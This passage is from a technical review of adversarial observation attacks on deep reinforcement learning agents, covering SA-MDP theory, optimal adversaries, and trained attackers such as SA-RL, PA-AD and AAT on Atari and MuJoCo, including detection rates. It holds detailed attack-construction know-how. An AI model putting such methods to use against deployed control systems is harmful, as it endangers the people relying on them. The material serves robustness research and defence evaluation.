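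A shared architecture may also help, but Inkawhich and colleagues got strong transfer from an imitator with a different design. A shared architecture isn't enough on its own, either. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested robot policies trained on demonstrations with different algorithms but the same type of image encoder. On the easiest task, perturbations computed for one algorithm had only a small effect on the others.

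Within a single game, the best-supported explanation for transfer is that agents learn to use the same features of the task. Inkawhich and colleagues' psychic never received actions or rewards, yet its perturbations lowered the victim's return. To predict the next frame, it had to track moving objects, including many that the victim also needs to track. In Seaquest, the imitator relied on mostly the same parts of the image as the victim. The assessor relied less on the victim's submarine and more on the objects around it, which is consistent with its weaker attacks.

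Shared task features such as a ball or paddles are a poor explanation for transfer between games, because Road Runner has neither. Korkmaz argues that agents in all these games learn the same kind of fragile visual features. But the agents also have similar convolutional networks and preprocessing, which could make them sensitive to the same patterns regardless of what they have learned. Gaussian noise is a weak control because a fixed pattern of strong local changes might disturb such networks more than noise of the same norm, even if the pattern wasn't designed to mislead an agent. A better control would move the altered patches to random positions while keeping their shape and strength.

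## What theory says about the strongest attack

Each attack described so far follows some rule for choosing perturbations, so testing an agent with it gives only a lower bound on how much return the agent can lose. A defender would rather know the most the agent can lose. The optimal adversary is the attacker that, within a fixed budget, reduces a fixed policy's expected return the most. Russo and Proutiere (2019) formulated this attacker's problem mathematically in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A year later, Zhang and colleagues developed a fuller theory in the paper that introduced the MAD and robust Sarsa attacks.

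### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment. It consists of states, actions, rewards $R(s,a,s')$ and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which depend only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues added an allowed set $B(s)$, which contains the states an attacker may show the agent in place of $s$, and an adversary $\nu$, which picks one of them. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Each step works as follows:

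1. The environment is in state $s$, and the attacker picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
2. The agent sees $\nu(s)$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$.
3. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, starting from the true state $s$.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $B(s)$ contains every point within $\epsilon$ of $s$, but the set can be defined in any way, such as all the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error.

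Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the agent's expected return from $s$ under the optimal adversary. It satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

For each false state $\hat s$, the sums give the agent's expected reward at this step plus the discounted value of the next state. The attacker picks the false state with the lowest total. Because $\tilde V$ also appears on the right side of the equation, the total includes the effect of the best possible attacks at later steps.

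### The attacker's own decision problem

This equation is solvable because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The agent's policy is fixed, so the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment, as Yamabe and colleagues' imitation attack does. The attacker's actions are the false states in $B(s)$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Standard results about MDPs then imply that a single adversary is optimal from every starting state, and that it needs neither randomness nor memory of earlier steps.

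For a small problem, a computer can find the solution by setting every state's value to zero and repeatedly applying the right side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 passes are enough to reduce the error to 1 percent of its original size.

An Atari agent's input is far too large for this. If the attacker can raise or lower each of the 28,224 input values by one brightness level, or leave it unchanged, $B(s)$ has $3^{28{,}224}$ members, a number with more than 13,000 digits. Attacks such as SA-RL and PA-AD therefore use a trained network to approximate the solution.

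Russo and Proutiere let the attacker's reward be any function of the true state and the agent's action. For example, the attacker could be rewarded for guiding the agent to particular states or for making a motor waste energy. Steering attacks are therefore the same kind of problem as attacks on return, with a different reward. In their terms, a white-box attacker knows the environment's dynamics and rewards as well as the policy, and can solve the MDP directly. A black-box attacker sees only the states and its own rewards, and must learn by trial and error.

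They also found that when an attack aims to minimize a deterministic agent's return, two false states that cause the same action do the same damage. An attacker who can see the agent's actions can therefore learn the value of each action under continued attack. In Pong, this means learning six values per state instead of one for every possible image.

### Myopic and planning attackers

A myopic attacker chooses each perturbation as if it were the last. Suppose an agent has three actions with these returns:

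| Action | If nothing more goes wrong | If the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | −10 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |

The second action leads to a state where one more perturbation would reduce the agent's return from 8 to −10. A myopic attacker compares the Q-values for normal play, which are 10, 8 and 6, so it forces the third action and reduces the return by 4. A planning attacker accounts for the later perturbation and compares 10, −10 and 6, so it forces the second action and reduces the return by 20. A better critic would not help the myopic attacker, because its Q-values are already exact.

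Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that four common step-by-step objectives can each fail to produce the optimal adversary: lowering the probability of the preferred action (used by Huang and colleagues), raising the probability of the worst action, minimizing the Q-value (used by robust Sarsa), and maximizing the change in the action distribution (used by MAD).

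In some of their counterexamples, the strongest attacker makes the agent more likely to take its preferred action. Similarly, if the trap in the table were behind the first action instead of the second, the best attack would be to leave the first observation alone and let the agent reach the trap. FGSM would protect the agent by pushing it toward one of the other actions.

The proofs show that such tasks exist but don't establish that they are common. Planning probably matters less in Pong, where play restarts after every point, than in tasks where an early mistake can leave the agent in a fragile position.

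Sun, Zheng and colleagues also proved that at least one optimal adversary always pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. Choosing the direction is the hard part, as in the earlier two-motor example.

### Russo and Proutiere's experiments

Russo and Proutiere compared step-by-step attacks with an exact solution on a 6-by-6 grid. The agent had to reach one of two opposite corners and lost a point for every step, and the attacker could misreport the agent's position by one cell. They adapted Pattanaik and colleagues' attack to check every allowed false position, but it still did less damage than the exact solution. The shortfall must therefore come from the attack's short-sighted objective rather than an incomplete search.

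For larger tasks, they trained the attacker with DDPG. In mountain car, an unattacked agent took an average of 103 steps to climb the hill. A gradient attack based on Pattanaik and colleagues' objective raised this to 135 steps, and the trained attacker raised it to 163. A second version of the trained attacker, which also used the victim's gradients to guide its exploration, raised it to 174. Both attackers had an epsilon of 0.05.

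The Pong experiment simplified the problem by describing the screen with four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle's. At each step the attacker could change one of these numbers by one pixel, for instance by drawing a paddle one pixel too high. The DQN agent had been winning with the maximum score, but after the attacker had trained for about 500 episodes, the agent's score was close to the lowest possible. The attacker altered only a few pixels in one frame at a time and used ordinary 8-bit brightness values, so its perturbations could survive in a real video signal.

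Only the grid attack is optimal in the strict sense. Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out that an attack can have an optimal formulation, meaning that solving it perfectly would produce an optimal adversary, even though the training algorithm finds a weaker one.

### A three-state example

The theoretical results are less favorable to the defender. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has three states arranged in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move to the next state". The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

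Without an attack, the best policy is to move in state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. Under attack, this policy earns nothing. When the agent is in state 1, the attacker shows it state 2, so it stays, and when it is in state 2 or 3, the attacker shows it state 1, so it moves.

| Policy under attack | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
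| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move by coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the same rules and shows that a coin toss is not the best way to randomize here. The last four policies ignore the observation, so the attacker cannot affect them. Ignoring the observation is sensible only because the attacker in this example can make it worthless. When $B(s)$ is small, an agent that ignored its input would lose far more reward than it protected from the attack.

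Six of the eight deterministic policies stay on some observations and move on others. The attacker can always show such an agent an observation that causes the wrong action, so all six earn nothing. "Always stay" is worse than the coin toss from state 1, and "always move" is worse from every state. So no deterministic policy matches or beats the coin toss from every state. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

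### Whether a best policy exists

An ordinary MDP of this kind also has a policy that is best from every state at once, but an SA-MDP may not. In the three-state task, such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, since "always stay" does. To earn 100 there, the agent must stay whatever it observes, because the attacker can show it anything. It then also stays in state 1 and earns nothing, although the coin toss earns 50 there.

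The result depends on requiring the best return from every state. If the designer knows how often the agent starts in each state, a finite task like this one has a policy with the highest average return. For example, if all starting states are equally likely, "always stay" averages 66.7 and the coin toss averages 50. But the agent will do badly from some states.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the conflict rarely arises in practice. They restrict $B(s)$ to false states that have the same best action as the true state. The policy that is optimal without an attacker then takes the right action whichever of these states the attacker shows it, so it is also optimal under attack. They prove that the restriction changes $B(s)$ only near states where two actions tie for best or where the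 optimal Q-values jump, and argue that such states are rare in complex tasks.

States that are rare in the state space may still be common in play. An agent balancing a pole spends much of its time close to the border between "push left" and "push right". But if values change smoothly, a wrong action reduces the return only slightly when the two actions have nearly equal value, at least at a single step. The argument is therefore plausible for small budgets and smooth tasks, but weaker when the attacker can hide a nearby danger.

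If the best policy is naturally robust, trained agents must be fragile for another reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reason is ordinary training, which makes a network's errors small only on average. They construct a task in which a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to the correct one on average and choose the right action in nearly every state, yet almost every state has a misleading observation within the attacker's reach. If the largest error is small, only a few states in that task are vulnerable.

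Training against an attacker does not remove the conflict either. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary. The two have the same best policy under the restricted $B(s)$, but both tend to stop short of it, at a policy that no small change improves. On HalfCheetah, adversarial training raised the lowest return across six attacks from −213 to 1,079, but lowered the return without an attack from 5,048 to 1,412.

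### A limit on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. If an agent chooses "up" with probability 0.7 on the true observation and 0.6 on the false one, and "down" otherwise, the distance is 0.1. The limit is

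$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so no attack can reduce an agent's return by more than 100. The limit is therefore informative only when it is below 100, which requires a distance of less than about 0.005. This means the attacker cannot shift any action's probability by more than about half a percentage point in any state. For a PPO agent that controls one motor and varies its action with a standard deviation of 0.4, shifting the average action by about 0.005 already reaches that distance.

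The limit is useless for most deterministic agents. Their distance is 0 if no allowed perturbation changes any action and 1 otherwise, so the limit is either 0 or 19,802. In the three-state task, the best ordinary policy has a distance of 1 and loses 100. The coin-toss policy has a distance of 0, so its limit is 0 and it loses nothing.

The constant is so large because a wrong action can lose the agent nearly all the remaining return, up to 100, and the attacker can try to cause one at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the constant falls to 182 and the highest possible return to 10, so the limit is informative up to a distance of about 0.055.

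A better proof could not reduce the constant by much. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every safe action and nothing more after its first unsafe one. Without an attack it always acts safely, but the attacker can raise the chance of an unsafe action to 0.005 at every step. Its return then falls from 100 to about 67. The formula allows a loss of 99, three times the true loss, and the ratio approaches two as the shift gets smaller. The limit is therefore nearly right for tasks where one mistake ends all later reward, but far too pessimistic for tasks like Pong, where most mistakes barely reduce the return.

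Russo and Proutiere proved a similar limit:

$$\frac{2D}{1-\gamma}\big(\max|R|+\gamma\max|V^\pi|\big),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance. It is smaller for an agent with low returns, but such an agent also has less to lose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a highest value of 10, the limit is 2,180 times $D$, which is again informative only below about 0.005.

Both results give a reason to prefer smooth policies, whose action probabilities change slowly with the observation. Zhang and colleagues derived a training method from their result. The experimental support in Russo and Proutiere's study is weak. At an epsilon of 0.07, their trained attack reduced the performance of DQN agents by 30 percent in mountain car, but reduced that of DDPG agents by only 13 percent in the version with continuous actions. They attribute the difference to DDPG's smoother policies, but the two versions also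 differ in their actions and rewards.

### What the theory assumes

The central assumption is that the agent's policy is fixed and reacts only to the current observation. The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP only because the agent doesn't learn or adapt during the attack. A defender who wants the best policy must consider how the attacker would respond to each candidate. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that finding that policy, even approximately, is NP-hard in general when the attacker can alter observations. Nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most researchers believe no such method exists. The paper also shows that a defender can efficiently compute the best memoryless policy if the attacker cannot alter observations.

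Memory can greatly help the agent. In the three-state task, an agent that sees its rewards can start by staying once. If it earns 1, it must be in state 2 or 3 and can stay forever. If it earns nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and then stays. This policy earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, whatever the attacker shows. A deployed agent may not see its rewards, but one that knows its starting state could keep track of its position from its own moves.

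Russo and Proutiere describe an attacked agent's problem as partially observable, which means past observations carry useful information. In their mountain car and cart-pole experiments, a DQN variant with recurrent memory was harder to attack than ordinary DQN agents, though they trained only one recurrent agent per task. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria when policies may depend on the past. In an equilibrium, neither the agent nor the attacker can gain by changing strategy alone.

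Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state. This doesn't weaken the attacker if the agent is memoryless and each step has a separate budget, because the attacker's problem is then an MDP, which always has an optimal policy of this kind. But if the attacker may alter only a few observations per episode, the best choice also depends on how many attacks are left. Fan and colleagues gave their driving attacker this number as an input, which in effect adds it to the state. An attacker that can alter only the newest of four stacked frames has a similar problem, because its earlier perturbations are still in the agent's input. Attacks that must look consistent over time, such as illusory attacks, also need a record of what the agent has already seen.

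The agent also has to know the allowed set, $B(s)$. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) still use the same basic model, training a DQN to attack each fixed defender. They assume that the agent knows epsilon, or an upper bound on it, during training. They exclude changes that alter the meaning of an image by more than epsilon allows, such as those produced by diffusion models. A guarantee for one $B(s)$ does not cover perturbations outside it.

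The attacker in this model also knows the true state, which the agent does not. This assumption is realistic for an attacker inside the agent's software only if the input reveals the full state. An attacker who sees only the screen may also have to plan with incomplete information, and could do less damage than the optimal adversary.

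## Experiments with attackers that are themselves trained

Finding the optimal adversary is itself a decision problem, so an attacker can use the same algorithms that train agents. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to perturb the observations of MuJoCo agents and rewarded it for lowering their reward. Later papers call this method SA-RL. The antagonist attack of 2020 also used a trained second policy, but that policy chose when to attack and which action to induce, whereas the SA-RL network outputs the perturbation itself.

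### How SA-RL trains its attacker

The victim's weights stay frozen, and training repeats this loop:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$, with one number for each number in the observation.
2. The attacker clips each number to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and shows the victim $s+\Delta$.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state.
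4. The attacker records $-r$ as its own reward.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network so that it collects more reward.

The attacker never computes a gradient through the victim, so it doesn't need the victim's weights, but it must run the victim many times and see its rewards. Zhang and colleagues call the attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because a trained network only approximates the best adversary.

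An attacker that plans ahead can also exploit a victim that doesn't use a neural network. In a small grid with one target and several traps, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an exact table of the best action in each square. An attacker that misreported the agent's position by one square still repeatedly drove it into a trap.

### SA-RL against heuristic attacks

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents. The imitator attack, from Inkawhich and colleagues, computes perturbations on a copy of the victim.

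| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Imitator | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |

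SA-RL did the most damage on all four tasks, though its lead over robust Sarsa was modest on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Ant, robust Sarsa made the robots stop, which earns them close to nothing, while SA-RL made them run backward. Running backward takes a long series of coordinated errors, which one would expect from an attacker that plans.

The comparison favors SA-RL somewhat. For each victim, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers with different settings and reported the most damaging one, while they made 30 attempts with robust Sarsa. Choosing the best attacker is legitimate for finding an agent's weaknesses, but it makes the two methods harder to compare.

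The trained attackers were also not always the strongest. Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL to five of the paper's 28 agents, which include agents with memory and agents trained to resist attack. An optimal adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget. Some of the five gaps could be noise, but on one Walker2d agent robust Sarsa reduced the return to 3,239, while SA-RL reduced it only to 3,663. Even the best of more than 100 trained attackers was probably not optimal against that agent.

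### Why SA-RL struggles with images

Each action of an attacker targeting an Atari agent is a whole image, which amounts to 28,224 numbers if the attacker alters all four stacked frames. An untrained attacker chooses these numbers more or less at random and has to learn from the victim's rewards which choices helped.

Small random changes have little effect on an Atari agent, as the linear example in the first section showed. They are unlikely to alter its action, so the attacker gets nearly the same reward whatever it tries and has almost nothing to learn from. A hopper's observation has only 11 numbers, and random noise alone reduced the agent's return by a third at the budget in the table, so an attacker there gets useful feedback from the start.

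### A director and an actor

Sun, Zheng and colleagues designed PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) to avoid this problem. Sun, Zheng and colleagues split the attack into two parts. A trained network, the director, decides how the victim's behavior should change. The actor, which is an ordinary gradient attack and needs no training, computes a perturbation that changes it that way. Each step works as follows:

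1. The director reads the true state and picks a direction $d$ in which to push the victim's action probabilities.
2. The actor uses the victim's weights to find a perturbation within the budget that pushes them in that direction.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.

Suppose a victim has three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The direction $(-1, 0, 1)$ means "less of the first action and more of the third". The entries of $d$ always sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. In practice, the actor looks for the false observation $\hat s$ that maximizes

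$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,d\big).$$

The first term rewards a large change in the probabilities, and the second rewards a change that points in the director's chosen direction. Varying the weight $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 had little effect, leaving an Ant agent with returns between −2,239 and −2,597.

For a deterministic agent such as a DQN, the director chooses the action the victim should take. For a robot, it chooses a set of target torques, and the actor brings the victim's torques as close to them as it can.

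The director has a much smaller action space than the SA-RL attacker. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director picks one of them when attacking a DQN, or outputs up to 18 numbers when attacking a stochastic agent, instead of thousands of pixel values. For Ant, it outputs eight torques instead of 111 changes to the observation. The director also gets useful feedback from the start, because the actor pushes the victim as far as it can even when the director's choices are random. Before training, PA-AD behaves much like MAD, while SA-RL behaves like random noise.

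### Why an optimal attack lies on the boundary

Splitting the attack this way doesn't exclude the best result, because the attacker never needs a gentler push to achieve it. The theorem of Sun, Zheng and colleagues from the previous section shows that at least one optimal attack lies on the outer boundary of the policies that the attacker can produce within its budget, where it can't push the action probabilities any further in the same direction.

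The case of two actions shows why. Suppose that in one state the victim goes left with probability 0.8, and the attacker can move this probability anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95. Call the probability $p$ and keep the behavior in all other states fixed. The return from this state is

$$V(p)=\frac{A(p)}{1-D(p)},$$

where $A(p)$ is the discounted reward the agent expects before it next comes back to this state, and $D(p)$ is the discounted probability that it comes back. Both are linear in $p$. A ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator either never rises or never falls as $p$ increases, so the lowest return is at 0.6 or at 0.95. With more actions, the same argument applies along every line that starts at the victim's original probabilities.

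The director therefore only has to learn the direction, and the actor can always push as far as possible. SA-RL can't use this shortcut because the result applies to action probabilities, not pixels, and a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full budget may barely change the probabilities.

The guarantee also assumes that the director finds its best policy and the actor finds the best perturbation. In the main Atari tests, the actor took only one FGSM step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues report that PA-AD found the optimal attacker in three small example environments, but nobody can check whether it does so in a full Atari game.

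### PA-AD on Atari and MuJoCo

The Atari table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes. The budgets are $\ell_\infty$ limits on changes to pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. The momentum attack is an iterative version of FGSM. The critic attack doesn't apply to A2C agents because they have no Q-network.

| Victim and game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | Momentum | Critic | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
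|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
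| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 | 1,661 | 507 |
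| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C, Road Runner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

SA-RL did about as much damage as random noise in every row, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. PA-AD lowered the agent's score the most throughout. Its advantage was large in Road Runner, Tutankham and Alien, but against the DQN in Seaquest the momentum attack, which needs no training, was nearly as effective. In Pong, changes of a twentieth of one 8-bit brightness level were enough to make the DQN agent lose every point.

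The critic attack did worse than FGSM in six of the seven DQN games, although it chooses its target action by value and takes ten steps instead of one. A likely reason is that an attack with such a small budget often can't make the victim take the worst action, so targeting it leaves the victim's choice unchanged. PA-AD's director learns from what the victim does, so it can learn to target actions that are both harmful and achievable within the budget.

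On the MuJoCo tasks, Sun, Zheng and colleagues used PA-AD to attack the same PPO agents with the same budgets as in the SA-RL table. PA-AD reduced returns to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant, all well below those under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the stronger attack, reducing the return to −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD. This shows that an attack with an optimal formulation can still fall short of the worst case.

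### Conditioning each perturbation on earlier ones

In February 2026, He and colleagues proposed the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT). It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to generate the next perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations. The transformer processes three windows of this history at once, covering the last 5, 10 and 20 steps.

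AAT learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of simpler attacks, including FGSM, the strategically timed attack and random noise. For each recorded perturbation, two value networks estimate its advantage $A$, which is how much better it served the attacker than was usual in that situation. Rare perturbations can get wildly high estimates, so He and colleagues compress them:

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}.$$

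With $\lambda=1$, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

A record of earlier perturbations may help the attacker by making learning easier or by making up for information that four frames leave out. If the victim has no memory and its observation reveals the full state, some attacker without memory is optimal, so the record isn't needed in principle. The record mattered in tests on a simulated hopper, where the victim kept a return of 118 under the standard windows and 583 when all three windows covered only 5 steps.

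The next table compares AAT with other attacks on three Atari games. AdvRL-GAN, TSGE and PIA are also trained attackers. Each number is an average over four victims, trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO. The black-box attackers could play the game but had to train on substitute agents.

| Game | Access | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AdvRL-GAN | TSGE | PIA | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
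| Breakout | White-box | 396 | 36 | 53 | 28 | 20 | 39 | 7 |
| Breakout | Black-box | 396 | 124 | 109 | 45 | 60 | 67 | 23 |
| Pong | White-box | 20.6 | −20.2 | −15.2 | −15.5 | −16.0 | −17.7 | −20.4 |
| Pong | Black-box | 20.6 | 19.7 | −12.3 | −12.9 | −11.0 | −10.9 | −18.0 |
| Chopper Command | White-box | 3,719 | 452 | 872 | 1,370 | 975 | 1,024 | 415 |
| Chopper Command | Black-box | 3,719 | 2,181 | 1,282 | 1,875 | 1,579 | 1,781 | 611 |

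The table leaves out the other three games, where most of the black-box results look like copying errors. These results also disagree with another table in the paper. For example, a DQN's score on Qbert under AAT is 51 in one table and 599 in the other.

In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks that these victims played from images, AAT reduced the return of a walker trained with D4PG (a successor of DDPG) to 61 in the white-box test and 128 in the black-box test. In Google's football simulator, gradient attacks such as FGSM often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent, which is worse than simply failing, as with the robots that ran backward.

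He and colleagues also report that AAT is harder to detect than FGSM. In Pong, two detectors caught 45 and 35 percent of AAT's altered observations, compared with 83 and 77 percent of FGSM's. But AAT alters every observation, so a detector has many chances to catch it. If the weaker detector's errors were independent, it would have about a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of any ten altered observations.

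### Whether a 3 percent gain means attacks are near the limit

He et al. put AAT's gain over earlier trained attackers at roughly 3 percent, but don't explain how they calculated it. The white-box averages on Breakout give a similar figure if we measure the share of the original score that each attack removes. TSGE removed 94.9 percent and AAT 98.3 percent, a difference of 3.4 percentage points. The gain looks larger if we compare the scores that remained, which were 20 under TSGE and 7 under AAT, a reduction of about two thirds.

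A small gain could mean that the simple attacks are already close to the worst case. This is true in white-box Pong, but only because scores cannot go below −21. FGSM had already reached −20.2, so no attacker could have beaten it by more than 0.8 points. AAT's lead was larger in the black-box tests, where the simple attacks left more room for improvement.

The $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 also makes the white-box Atari tests too easy. The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.0002 that Sun, Zheng and colleagues used for the DQN in Pong permits an $\ell_2$ change of at most 0.034, about 45 times less. Under that smaller budget, FGSM reduced the score to −10 and PA-AD reduced it to −21, so the scores still separated a good attack from a better one. The white-box Atari tests therefore look saturated and give little evidence of how close AAT would come to the optimum under a tighter budget.

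The PA-AD attackers in the 2026 tests may have been poorly trained, which would inflate AAT's lead. In white-box Breakout and Chopper Command, they did less damage than FGSM to all four victims, whereas PA-AD beat FGSM in all 13 comparisons by Sun, Zheng and colleagues.

Ant is a better environment for testing whether attacks can get stronger, because its return can fall far below zero. Against the same agent and with the same budget, MAD reduced the return to 1,759, robust Sarsa to 268, SA-RL to −872 and PA-AD to −2,580. These returns show no sign of leveling off, and there is no reason to assume that PA-AD reached the lowest possible return.

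### What a successful attacker establishes

Like the simpler attacks, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, but it raises that bound, which shows that earlier robustness scores were too high, sometimes by a wide margin. One Ant agent trained to resist attack kept a return of 4,662 under MAD, 3,412 under robust Sarsa and 2,511 under SA-RL, but its return fell to −1,296 when Sun, Zheng and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD.

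The same limit applies to recent defenses, such as the one Venkatesh and colleagues tested with a trained DQN attacker. The agent's worst-case return may be lower than the return they measured.

### The cost of a trained attacker, and what failure means

Training an attacker takes about as much play as training the victim. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained their Atari DQN agents for 6 million frames and the attackers for 5 million. AAT learns from recordings, but 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each would total 40 million steps. The recordings also have to contain effective attacks. When AAT learned only from episodes with random perturbations, a DQN agent in Seaquest still scored 2,326 points, down from 2,385.

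Searching for good settings multiplies the training time. The PA-AD results on MuJoCo come from the best of 50 attackers. One Ant attacker took 3.76 hours to train on a graphics card, so 50 would take 188 hours. After training, the attacks are fast. For AAT, He and colleagues report about 2 milliseconds per perturbation, though another of their tables lists 125 milliseconds on Hopper with the same windows.

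SA-RL also requires less access than PA-AD, since it needs only a running victim and its rewards, while PA-AD needs the victim's weights. Sun, Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes PA-AD more useful to defenders than to attackers, because defenders always have the weights of their own agents. An outsider could train PA-AD on a substitute agent and hope that the perturbations transfer to the victim, but would lose the guarantee.

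Most attempts to train an attacker fail, even against a fragile agent. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers on Walker2d, trying 216 combinations of settings for each method. The agent's return without an attack was 4,472. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most SA-RL attackers left it between 4,000 and 4,500, doing less damage than random noise. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to below 2,000.

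A defender who tried ten of those SA-RL settings at random would have had a 95 percent chance of missing the only one that worked well, and might have concluded that the agent was safe. With PA-AD, the chance of all ten failing would have been about 11 percent. A failed attacker is therefore evidence of safety only if the defender also shows that the same training procedure, with the same number of attempts, succeeds against an agent known to be fragile, and even then a stronger attack might exist.

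## Tests of agents trained or certified to resist attack

Several attacks can drive an ordinary agent's return close to its minimum, so it is hard to tell which is strongest. Attacks are easier to compare on agents trained to resist them. Tests on these agents also show which weaknesses remain after training has removed the easy ones.

### Retraining on attacked observations

The simplest defence is to attack an agent during training and let it learn from the altered observations. Kos and Song tried this on their Pong agent in 2017, and the retrained agent withstood FGSM better. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), Behzadan and Munir put attacked frames into the replay memory of DQN agents. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that this raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a loss.

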